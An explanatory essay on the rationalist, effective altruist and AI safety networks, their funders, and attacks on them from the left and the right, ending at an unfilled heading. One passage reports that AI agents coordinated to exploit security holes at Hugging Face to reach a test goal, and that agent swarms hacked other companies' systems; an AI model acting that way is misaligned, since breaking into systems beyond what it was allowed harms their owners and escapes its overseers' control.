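# AI Safety, the Rationalist Community and the Left-Right Culture Wars

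## Who the rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety advocates are

The rationalist community, effective altruism and AI safety are three overlapping networks, strongest around the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford. Their members did much of the early work on the idea that advanced AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. Rationalists try to reason better, and gather around the website LessWrong and related blogs. Effective altruists (EAs) use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and time. AI safety advocates work to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, including loss of human control. Since about 2013, critics on the left have attacked them as reactionaries, or for distracting from the harms AI already does. Since 2023, technology investors, and later the Trump administration, have attacked them as progressive elitists who would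 hold back American industry. Both sets of critics tend to treat the three networks as one. The differences between the networks are real but hard to see from outside, and some of the people critics name most often say they don't belong to any of them.

### LessWrong and the rationalists

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, launched Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the ways human judgement goes wrong. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009, with his old posts, known as the Sequences, as its first content. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander joined soon afterwards and left around 2013 to write his own blog, Slate Star Codex. According to a history on the EA Forum, activity on LessWrong then fell to a fraction of its peak by 2015. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017. Since 2021 that team has worked under the name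 Lightcone Infrastructure and has taken on other projects for the community.

The worry about AI is older than the website. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Someone can be a rationalist without sharing Yudkowsky's fears. Hanson argued against his forecasts at length on Overcoming Bias itself in 2008.

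Nobody admits or expels members of these groups. Han, in *Rat Traps*, an essay on the rationalist blogs as a literary genre, describes following the blogs for years without attending a meetup or taking part in LessWrong. Han observes that because membership is so open, the worst fans can end up representing everyone.

### Effective altruism

EA instead grew out of moral philosophy and charity evaluation. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if we ought to ruin our clothes to save a drowning child, we also ought to give up comforts to save lives in distant countries. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance to launch GiveWell, which measures how much good charities do per dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income. A short history of the movement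 in The Standard lists its three big causes today as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk.

Effective altruists (EAs) treat AI as a catastrophic risk, a concern tied to longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority. If the future could hold vastly more people than the present, even a small cut in existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) looks enormously valuable. Many EAs never accepted this argument, or accepted it late. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety gets the most emphasis at present but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety".

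### Who belongs to what

A person who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities on GiveWell's advice is an effective altruist, and may have no opinion about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI and who now warns that it may become uncontrollable, is an AI safety advocate who came to the subject through neither LessWrong nor EA. Yudkowsky is a rationalist and an AI safety advocate, yet Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions, calls him a well-known figure in EA. Karnofsky went from GiveWell to running the largest EA funder, and then to a job at the AI company Anthropic, so the guide's division between EAs, who mostly fund safety work, and "safetyists", who do the research and the campaigning, is too neat.

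Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Karnofsky led, did not always agree with MIRI, the rationalists' own institute. When its staff recommended $500,000 for MIRI, they wrote that they did so "despite our strong reservations" about MIRI's research.

AI ethics is a separate camp from AI safety and is often hostile to it. Its members work on harms that AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models, is one of its best-known figures.

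Some people with close ties to EA reject the label. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he is not part of EA. His sister Daniela, the company's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she does not identify with the term, and the philosopher Amanda Askell, an early employee, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) sets these denials beside a memo, then circulating in the White House, that places Dario among the people who built the EA network. Karnofsky was once Dario's roommate and later married Daniela, and *Time* magazine found deep EA connections among Anthropic's early staff and funders. These ties don't make the denials false, because EA has no membership list and a person can have friends, investors and a brother-in-law in the movement while rejecting its beliefs. Dario also has good reason to distance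 himself from EA now that the name has become a liability, so his denial is weak evidence either way.

### Who pays

By far the largest sums come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, formed a partnership with GiveWell that grew into Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that the couple had given over $4 billion to date and that its AI safety work began in 2015. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, as Scribner (2026) notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The grant looks odd now because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since helped to found Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns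 against candidates who favour AI regulation.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its funding for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and will likely exceed $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend.

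EA's defenders often argue, as Robinson told AFP, that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. That is true of the past, but the gap has narrowed sharply in 2026. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, so its AI portfolio was about a third of the total. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecasts grants that approach or exceed $1 billion this year, which is roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety.

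Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is next among the donors whose giving is on record. Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, reports $51 million in grants for 2024, the last year of a five-year pledge. Much of his giving runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of evaluators recommends grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants for 2025, in a round with separate "Freedom" and "Fairness" tracks. The varied recipients include MIRI ($1.6 million, most of it conditional on matching gifts from others), Lightcone ($1.3 million), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right ($777,000), and a "responsible AI" laboratory at Cornell ($170,000).

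Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who later became one of Donald Trump's most prominent backers in Silicon Valley, paid for some of the early work and helped finance the Singularity Institute's annual summits from 2006. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation's lifetime total as $1,627,000, within $5,000 of Tallinn's direct gifts. Open Philanthropy's total is $15.9 million, nearly ten times as much. MIRI classes the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor, meaning that it has given less than $500 in the last five years.

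Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was for a few years the public face of EA. He said that he went into finance to make a fortune he could give away, and he invested early in Anthropic. His trading firm, Alameda Research, gave MIRI $132,226. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. EA had grown steadily until the collapse, which by AFP's account damaged it badly. The movement lost a donor whom it had held up as proof that its ideas worked in practice. Robinson described several difficult years and then a recovery, citing attendance at a New York conference in October 2026. That is weak evidence of a recovery, since people also came out of curiosity about a movement the White House had just denounced.

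### One list of donors, two enemies

Moskovitz and Thiel backed opposing sides in the 2016 election. Thiel spoke at the Republican convention and had given Republicans $2 million. Moskovitz and Tuna pledged $20 million to defeat Trump, which made them the second-largest contributors to the Democrats in that cycle, according to the Daily Egyptian's *Facebook co-founder pledges $20 million to help Clinton defeat Trump*. PBS reported that Moskovitz had previously made only one federal contribution, of $5,200. The Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, says he had given over $74 million to Democratic-aligned political committees by 2022.

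Critics can therefore tie the movement to either Thiel or Moskovitz. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), an article in the left-leaning *New Republic*, names Thiel and Elon Musk as funders and finds common ground between the movement and the far right. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, from the partisan right-wing newsletter The Dossier, traces grants for AI journalism back to Moskovitz and calls him a "left-wing tech billionaire". Critics on both sides also use Bankman-Fried. The *New Republic* article opens with his fraud, and the headline *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) uses him to attack Anthropic, a company that the Trump administration dislikes.

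Both accounts cite real donations, but from different decades. The right's account describes current funding much more accurately, because Thiel's donations to MIRI ended years ago and Moskovitz's are still growing. Neither account covers every donor. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists three anonymous cryptocurrency investors among its largest donors, and outsiders cannot check their politics. A donor's votes are also weak evidence of what a grantee believes, particularly when the grantee has taken money from both left and right.

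### Four terms for the quarrel

A culture war is a political conflict that is more about identity, morality and status than economics, with fights over issues such as race, gender and speech. How to test AI models before release is an ordinary policy dispute, but the Defense Department turned it into a question of who counts as a proper American when it posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. Call-out culture means publicly shaming people or groups for offensive views or associations, often to have them excluded. The shaming can be based on a single link or guest list.

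An issue is politicised when parties and their leaders take sides on it, and polarised when the opinions of the parties' supporters move apart. Leaders can take sides long before their voters do, as happened with AI risk in September 2026. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and his officials attacked EA by name. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as culture war rhetoric meant to discredit a broader anxiety before it leads to legislation. The public had not split along party lines. A *Politico* poll found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. David Shor, a Democratic pollster, found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action, even after his survey mentioned the risk from China. The blogger thezvi reproduced the results with approval in *The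 AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. That same month, the Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both demanded restrictions on AI at a conference in Washington. However, the voters Shor surveyed ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, so their opinions may yet follow those of their leaders.

### Two waves of hostility

Criticism from the left did not stop when criticism from the right began, so the two lists overlap.

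Mainly from the left, from about 2013:

- November 2013: *TechCrunch* reports on neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement of bloggers with some ties to rationalist circles.
- June 2020: Scott Alexander takes Slate Star Codex offline because a *New York Times* reporter plans to print his full name.
- February 2021: The *New York Times* publishes its article on the blog and its readers.
- November 2022: FTX collapses.
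- January 2023: Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher of existential risk, apologises for a racist email from the 1990s.
- 2023: Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres popularise TESCREAL, an acronym that bundles rationalism and EA with five other futurist ideologies.
- June 2024: *The Guardian* reports on speakers at Manifest, a conference at Lightcone's venue in Berkeley.
- October 2026: *The New Republic* publishes Gyauch-Lewis's article.

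Mainly from the tech right (investors and executives allied with Trump who want light regulation) and the administration, from 2023:

- June 2023: The investor Marc Andreessen publishes "Why AI Will Save the World".
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman as chief executive and takes him back within days.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, an AI safety bill.
- October 2025: An account named "Doomers are dumb" turns to attacks on AI's critics; Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link it to Leading the Future.
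- Spring 2026: The Dossier publishes its investigation of Humans First, a conservative-facing group that staff of the Center for AI Safety founded; Musk and the White House adviser David Sacks spread it.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning about AI.
- Mid-September 2026: Trump and the Defense Department attack AI "doomers" and EA.
- Late September 2026: The memo against EA circulates in the White House.

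## The case from the left: AI risk as a reactionary project and a distraction

Critics on the left tend to make three complaints about the AI safety movement together: its ideas descend from eugenics, its talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, and a rich, mostly white and male network decides what counts as a risk. Someone can accept one complaint and reject another, for example by worrying a great deal about who holds power while thinking the eugenics story is bad history. The complaints about eugenics and power bear on whether to trust the people who warn of extinction. The warning is a distraction only if it is false or overblown, so anyone who makes that complaint needs a view on how dangerous AI is, although critics often write as if they don't need one.

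### Descent from eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published the historical argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They asked why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle more or less any intellectual task. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the values behind that goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism (using technology to enhance human beings), extropianism and cosmism (spreading new kinds of mind through space), singularitarianism (expecting superhuman machine intelligence fairly soon), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

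Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, traces transhumanism back to eugenics. Francis Galton and his followers wanted people with traits they prized to have more children, and people they judged unfit to have none. This first wave had faded by the 1970s. In the 1990s genetic engineering made it conceivable to "improve" human beings within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres call the enthusiasm that followed a second wave of eugenics. Transhumanism links the two waves, because eugenicists developed it. Globaia, a site that restates the paper for a general audience, dates the word to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959.

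On this account, the other six ideologies inherit transhumanism's ancestry and share many of its members. Their adherents tell the same story about the end of history, in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. They also share a preoccupation with IQ that goes back to the first eugenicists, and some leading figures have supported the work of Charles Murray, the American writer on race and intelligence. Gebru and Torres name eight current and former billionaires, including Thiel, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, who together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle and so helped drive the race for AGI.

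The last part of the argument is about the products. A system meant for every purpose has no specification, so nobody can design a test that shows what people should and shouldn't use it for. Its builders need so much data that they can't document what is in it. Calling the enterprise "safety" lets them pose as humanity's protectors while they avoid answering for what they have already released. The point about testing is the strongest in the paper. It doesn't depend on the claims about Galton, and an engineer who worries about losing control of AI could agree with it.

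Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI hold none of these views. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written after Sam Altman's return to OpenAI, Torres compares the two factions that do, effective altruism and effective accelerationism (e/acc, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible). On an imagined map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres places them about an inch apart and AI ethics three feet away from both.

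Torres acknowledges that accelerationists and longtermists differ. Accelerationists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or near zero, and most are libertarians who want the state to keep out. Longtermists think a badly designed AGI would kill everyone by default, and they want governments to regulate or pause the work. Torres also grants that "longtermist" would be a better label than "EA", since many effective altruists have little interest in AGI. The two factions are still close because both hope that AGI will carry humanity's descendants, most of them digital, across the universe.

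The two groups have similar views on what should exist in a million years, but they are at opposite extremes on what a legislature should do this year, which is the only one of those questions that legislatures deal with. On that question, the ethics camp is much closer to the safety people, since both want binding rules on the companies.

Ozy Brennan makes a version of this reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. Brennan concedes that the label is useful to outsiders. Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections and free speech that a medieval peasant would notice, and Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that a newcomer to Silicon Valley could miss. Both think that human minds aren't special, that the future will get strange quickly, and that AI will decide much of it. But Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop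 indefinitely, and Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan argues that Torres repeatedly treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it.

Brennan also makes a more basic objection, to Torres's claim that longtermists would sacrifice living people for trillions of hypothetical ones. Brennan answers that hardly anyone in AI safety reasons from a one-in-a-billion chance, because they expect powerful AI within decades and think it may well kill people who are alive now. Whether someone puts AI or climate change first depends mainly on whether they believe that, and very little on their philosophy. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts them close to Yudkowsky on the policy that matters most.

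Brennan deals mainly with Torres's popular writing and says almost nothing about the eugenic history. Even if that history is accurate, it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, just as Galton's eugenics doesn't discredit regression, a method he introduced and critics of eugenics also use. The history would matter more if people feared AI only because they had absorbed a transhumanist story about the end of the world. But Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, came to fear it through computer science.

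The history has more force as a reason for distrust. Critics can fairly ask what sort of future the funders of AGI want and who would live in it. They can also point to the racist email for which Nick Bostrom apologised, or to the neoreactionary bloggers at the edge of the rationalist scene. The abstract describes such attitudes as "widespread" among members, but surveys of current members would test that claim better than intellectual history does.

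### From Google to the pause letter

The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety began with a dispute at Google in which the AI safety movement had no part. Gebru was co-leading the company's ethical AI team when she wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. Google's managers objected to the paper. Gebru says the company fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Bender's page of press coverage on the University of Washington website, *Stochastic Parrots*, lists headlines about the dispute from 3 December 2020. The paper came out the next year as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a name for systems that string together likely words without grasping what they mean.

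On 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited the parrots paper in support. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper who had worked on AI ethics at Google and was then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

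Three days after the letter, DAIR (2023) published a joint reply from the paper's authors. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they complained that the letter overshadowed these with warnings about "powerful digital minds" and left out the existing harms of worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism by name. They also noted that a footnote in the letter listed eugenics as only "potentially catastrophic".

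The reply contains a point about accountability that holds whatever one thinks of extinction risk. If journalists and officials describe an AI system as an agent with its own purposes, they draw attention away from the company that built it. Gebru was still making this point in autumn 2026. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) presents her argument that existing laws should make the companies liable, and that their appeals for new rules are "a ploy for regulatory capture".

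By the summer of 2023 both sides had settled into their positions. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna responded in *Scientific American* by pointing to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages, and they called the extinction threat imagined. *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editors, also cites a *Washington Post* article from the following week in which critics considered the subject closer to religion than research. In December *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described the start of a conflict over identity, in which people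 were joining a side as well as holding a view.

### Does talk of extinction distract?

Critics made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces for years before *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) first set it out as premises and a conclusion. In its reconstruction, the premises are that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. The conclusion is that such talk distracts from present harm.

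They find little evidence for any of the four effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation of both the boom and the alarm. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did it by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues' other example, Joe Biden's executive order on AI, covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Trump revoked it in January 2025, saying this would speed up AI development, so accelerationists rather than doomers are to blame for the loss of its protections.

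One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the defence comes partly from the people being criticised. The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. An official worried about biased outputs will want companies to clean their training data, which an official worried about loss of control may think useless.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a paid survey panel, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. The first, in February, surveyed 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, 4,800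 Americans. A control group read no headlines. Participants in the other groups read five news headlines with opening lines, all about extinction, all about present harms such as bias, or all about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not differ between groups.

In the first and third studies, the extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. If the distraction hypothesis is right, their concern about immediate harms should have dropped at the same time. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms, with P values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing 69 hypotheses.

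| What people rated about immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| AI can cause them (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one clearly differs from zero. If anything, frightening people about extinction made them slightly more worried about AI in general. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the second study, which is the largest estimate in the table and just misses the usual threshold for significance. It didn't recur in the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement, rather than one picked at random as in the second. The third study's unadjusted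 P value of 0.45 implies a plausible range of about −0.18 to +0.40 for its estimate, which excludes a fall as big as 0.42 but not a small one.

This is good evidence against the version of the claim in which individuals have a limited capacity for worry. It is much weaker evidence against the version that Gebru and Bender care about. A survey respondent can rate extinction and bias 8 each, but an editor with one front page, a senator with one hearing or a foundation officer with a fixed budget has to choose between them. The participants also read five headlines once, in 2024, whereas the critics are complaining about years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, makes the same distinction, counting the result against distraction in individuals but leaving open the effects on agenda-setting, funding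 and regulatory attention.

There is some evidence that warnings about extinction crowd out other AI news, though nobody has run an experiment on newsrooms. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an autumn 2026 essay by critics of the superintelligence idea, compares two stories from that year. The public learned in the summer that swarms of AI agents had been hacking other companies' systems, which produced a few headlines. Coxon's warning about extinction in September drew orders of magnitude more coverage. So extinction does crowd out other stories, but the hacking story was one the safety community had been desperate to publicise, and there is no sign that editors would otherwise have given the space to biased hiring software.

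Whether AI safety diverts money from AI ethics is even harder to judge. Coefficient Giving alone spends far more on AI safety than anyone spends on AI ethics. But that spending is a diversion only if Moskovitz and Tuna would otherwise have funded work like audits of facial recognition, and nobody has shown that they would. Public research budgets would be a better test, because a grant to one camp can reduce the other's share.

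### The premise about danger

The distraction argument rests on a claim that does bear on whether AI is dangerous, namely that the systems are much less capable than the alarm implies, so the catastrophe is science fiction. In 2023 the Stochastic Parrots authors could call powerful digital minds imaginary without sounding odd. Then, in July 2026, as Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* recounts, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to exploit security holes at Hugging Face to reach a goal in a test. The hack doesn't make extinction likely, and Big Technology itself calls AI staff's estimates of that probability guesswork. But it does mean that loss of control is now among the harms AI already causes.

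Such events only partly undermine Bender's case, because it rests on her principle that a system that learns only from the form of language can never learn meaning, however good its output gets. In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in early 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans argues that many readers have mistaken this philosophical definition for a measurement of ability. Kagan-Kans has a point, because even if Bender is right about meaning, a program can steal a password without understanding the word.

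Many critics add that the warnings are a sales pitch, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the apocalyptic storyline is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

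The theory that warnings about AI risk are marketing fits the events of autumn 2026 badly. Coxon's warning led politicians to call for hearings and pauses when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Big Technology judges that if this was marketing, it was a massive failure. The AI as Normal Technology essay suggests that the people raising the alarm are sincere but wrong, a possibility few people on either side consider. The suspicion of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because a licensing regime could suit large companies even if the publicity that produced it did not. Executives also say that their technology might destroy the world and then go back to work on it, which is puzzling and feeds all these suspicions.

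### Who decides what counts as a risk

The argument from power doesn't require anyone to be insincere or any of the history to be true. In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors agreed that unelected tech leaders should not decide the future of AI, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money shouldn't either. They wanted a say for immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling with their bills.

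This description of the safety world is largely right. Effective altruism's own surveys have repeatedly found that its members are mostly white and male, and two or three donors fund much of the field. Swoboda and colleagues object that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. They did, but that doesn't show who chose the sentence they signed.

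Press coverage adds to the effect. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complains that hardly anyone in the Coxon affair asked where the claims came from, because they assumed that the people who build the technology must know best. Bender similarly says in the article that the press believes insiders uncritically, whether they are boosters or doomers, and either ignores critics or treats them only as sceptics. Gebru has since told CNN, in an interview reported by Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, that treating AI mainly as a matter of national security pushes discrimination and corporate power into the background and can take decisions out of public debate.

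None of this shows that the network is wrong about extinction, since a narrow group can be right about the danger it studies. But a narrow group is likely to overlook other problems. In 2023, the pause letter called for a halt to the largest training runs but offered nothing to people already suffering from smaller systems. People should therefore defer to the safety community more on how a particular risk works than on which risks should come first.

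Part of the argument from power is directly about danger. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), their answer to the extinction statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argue that whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a rogue human with AI's help could do much earlier. They add that the greatest risks of past technologies came from people who used them to accumulate wealth and power, and that the executives who signed the statement are the people best placed to do so again. This theory of how AI could be catastrophic competes with the rogue-AI theory for regulators' attention, but both could easily be true.

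### Whether the camps are converging

Some writers on regulation have moved closer together. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take short-, mid- and long-term risks seriously but reject AGI and longtermism as distracting abstractions. Narayanan has moved further. In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, he and Sayash Kapoor say the safety and EA communities are right that the world spends far too little on defending against catastrophe. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels have recommended preparedness measures, most of which governments never carried out.

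The essay treats Dario Amodei's fear that swarms of agents could take over the entire internet as hyperbolic but worth studying. It also uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it can no longer withstand a shock. Under this idea, the harms listed by the ethics camp become part of the study of catastrophe.

They still reject longtermism, and they think the way to reduce the risk of engineered pandemics is to strengthen public defences, whereas many safety researchers would start with the AI models. Better-known critics have not softened. Lennard, Duran and Gebru made their criticisms between September and November 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, and Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions, from the same autumn, still lists AI ethics and the "safetyists" as separate camps. The agreement so far covers pandemics,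 cyberattacks and company liability, but not whom the public should believe.

The livelier argument is now within the left. Garrison Lovely spent five months on a cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin* about existential risk and the economics driving AI development. When he shared it on LessWrong, in *my cover story in jacobin on ai capitalism and the x risk*, one admiring reader hoped that the frequent references to EA would not put leftists off.

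Kagan-Kans made the case more rudely. He quoted four left-wing magazines, *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, all describing chatbots as machines that merely predict or rearrange words. He compared them with conservatives who used to argue that carbon dioxide makes up too little of the atmosphere to matter. He also found it odd to claim that bosses are ruthlessly replacing workers with a technology that can't do the work. In autumn 2025 *n+1* predicted that progress would stall, and within weeks three companies released clearly better models. Among political consultants, 44 percent of Republicans were using AI daily for work, against 28 percent of Democrats.

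Readers replied that Kagan-Kans had quoted sober criticisms and then accused the critics of refusing to listen. One of them, a historian, said that humanities professors know what the tools can do and are angry about their effect on teaching. The technology journalist Brian Merchant argued that the left already owns the issue. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, found that rebuttal persuasive but still mostly sided with Kagan-Kans, though as a progressive technology campaigner she had less to gain from doing so. Elected politicians have been quicker than the magazines to warn about AI, and Sanders did so before most writers on the left.

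The left-wing case for alarm borrows little from effective altruism. *the left should start taking ai capabilities seriously* blames an unrestrained arms race between companies and argues that the state should step in when markets ignore the damage they do. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that even a perfectly obedient AI could give destructive power to criminals, terrorists or governments. Scientists have used AI to design complete viral genomes, sixteen of which became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. A reader can accept both arguments without believing in AGI or thinking about the far future, and Gebru and Torres's history has no bearing on either.

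## The case from the right: AI safety as a project of progressive elites

Like some critics on the left, critics on the right object to the power of a small, rich network that claims to speak for humanity. But they see the network as progressive, and they want to stop it from obstructing American industry. They charge that "safety" is a euphemism for censorship, that regulation would protect the leading AI companies from competition, that a few effective altruist donors have manufactured the public's fear of AI, and that effective altruists' morality has no room for family, country or God.

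The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the first two charges, and an early form of the third, in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He expected activists to do to chatbots what he thought they had done to social media, where rules against hate speech kept growing until they covered ordinary opinions. He also borrowed an old story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked and bootleggers because the ban would make them rich. In AI, he wrote, the bootleggers were chief executives who asked for licences that would keep out newcomers. Many of the Baptists, he said, made their living as doomers, and their movement had become an apocalyptic cult. Four months later, in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", he listed "existential risk" among slogans he considered hostile to progress, along with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust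 and safety", thereby grouping Yudkowsky's cause with Gebru's.

UnHerd, a British opinion site, says that the environmental rules of the late twentieth century scarred investors like Andreessen, above all the rules on nuclear power, a technology campaigners had fought with "existential" arguments of their own. It's a serious precedent, because countries that gave up on reactors burned more coal, and the smoke killed people. But many of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who build it, whereas anti-nuclear campaigners had no commercial stake in reactors. That makes it more natural to suspect self-interest, but also more likely that the people giving the warnings know the technology.

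### How "safety" came to mean "woke"

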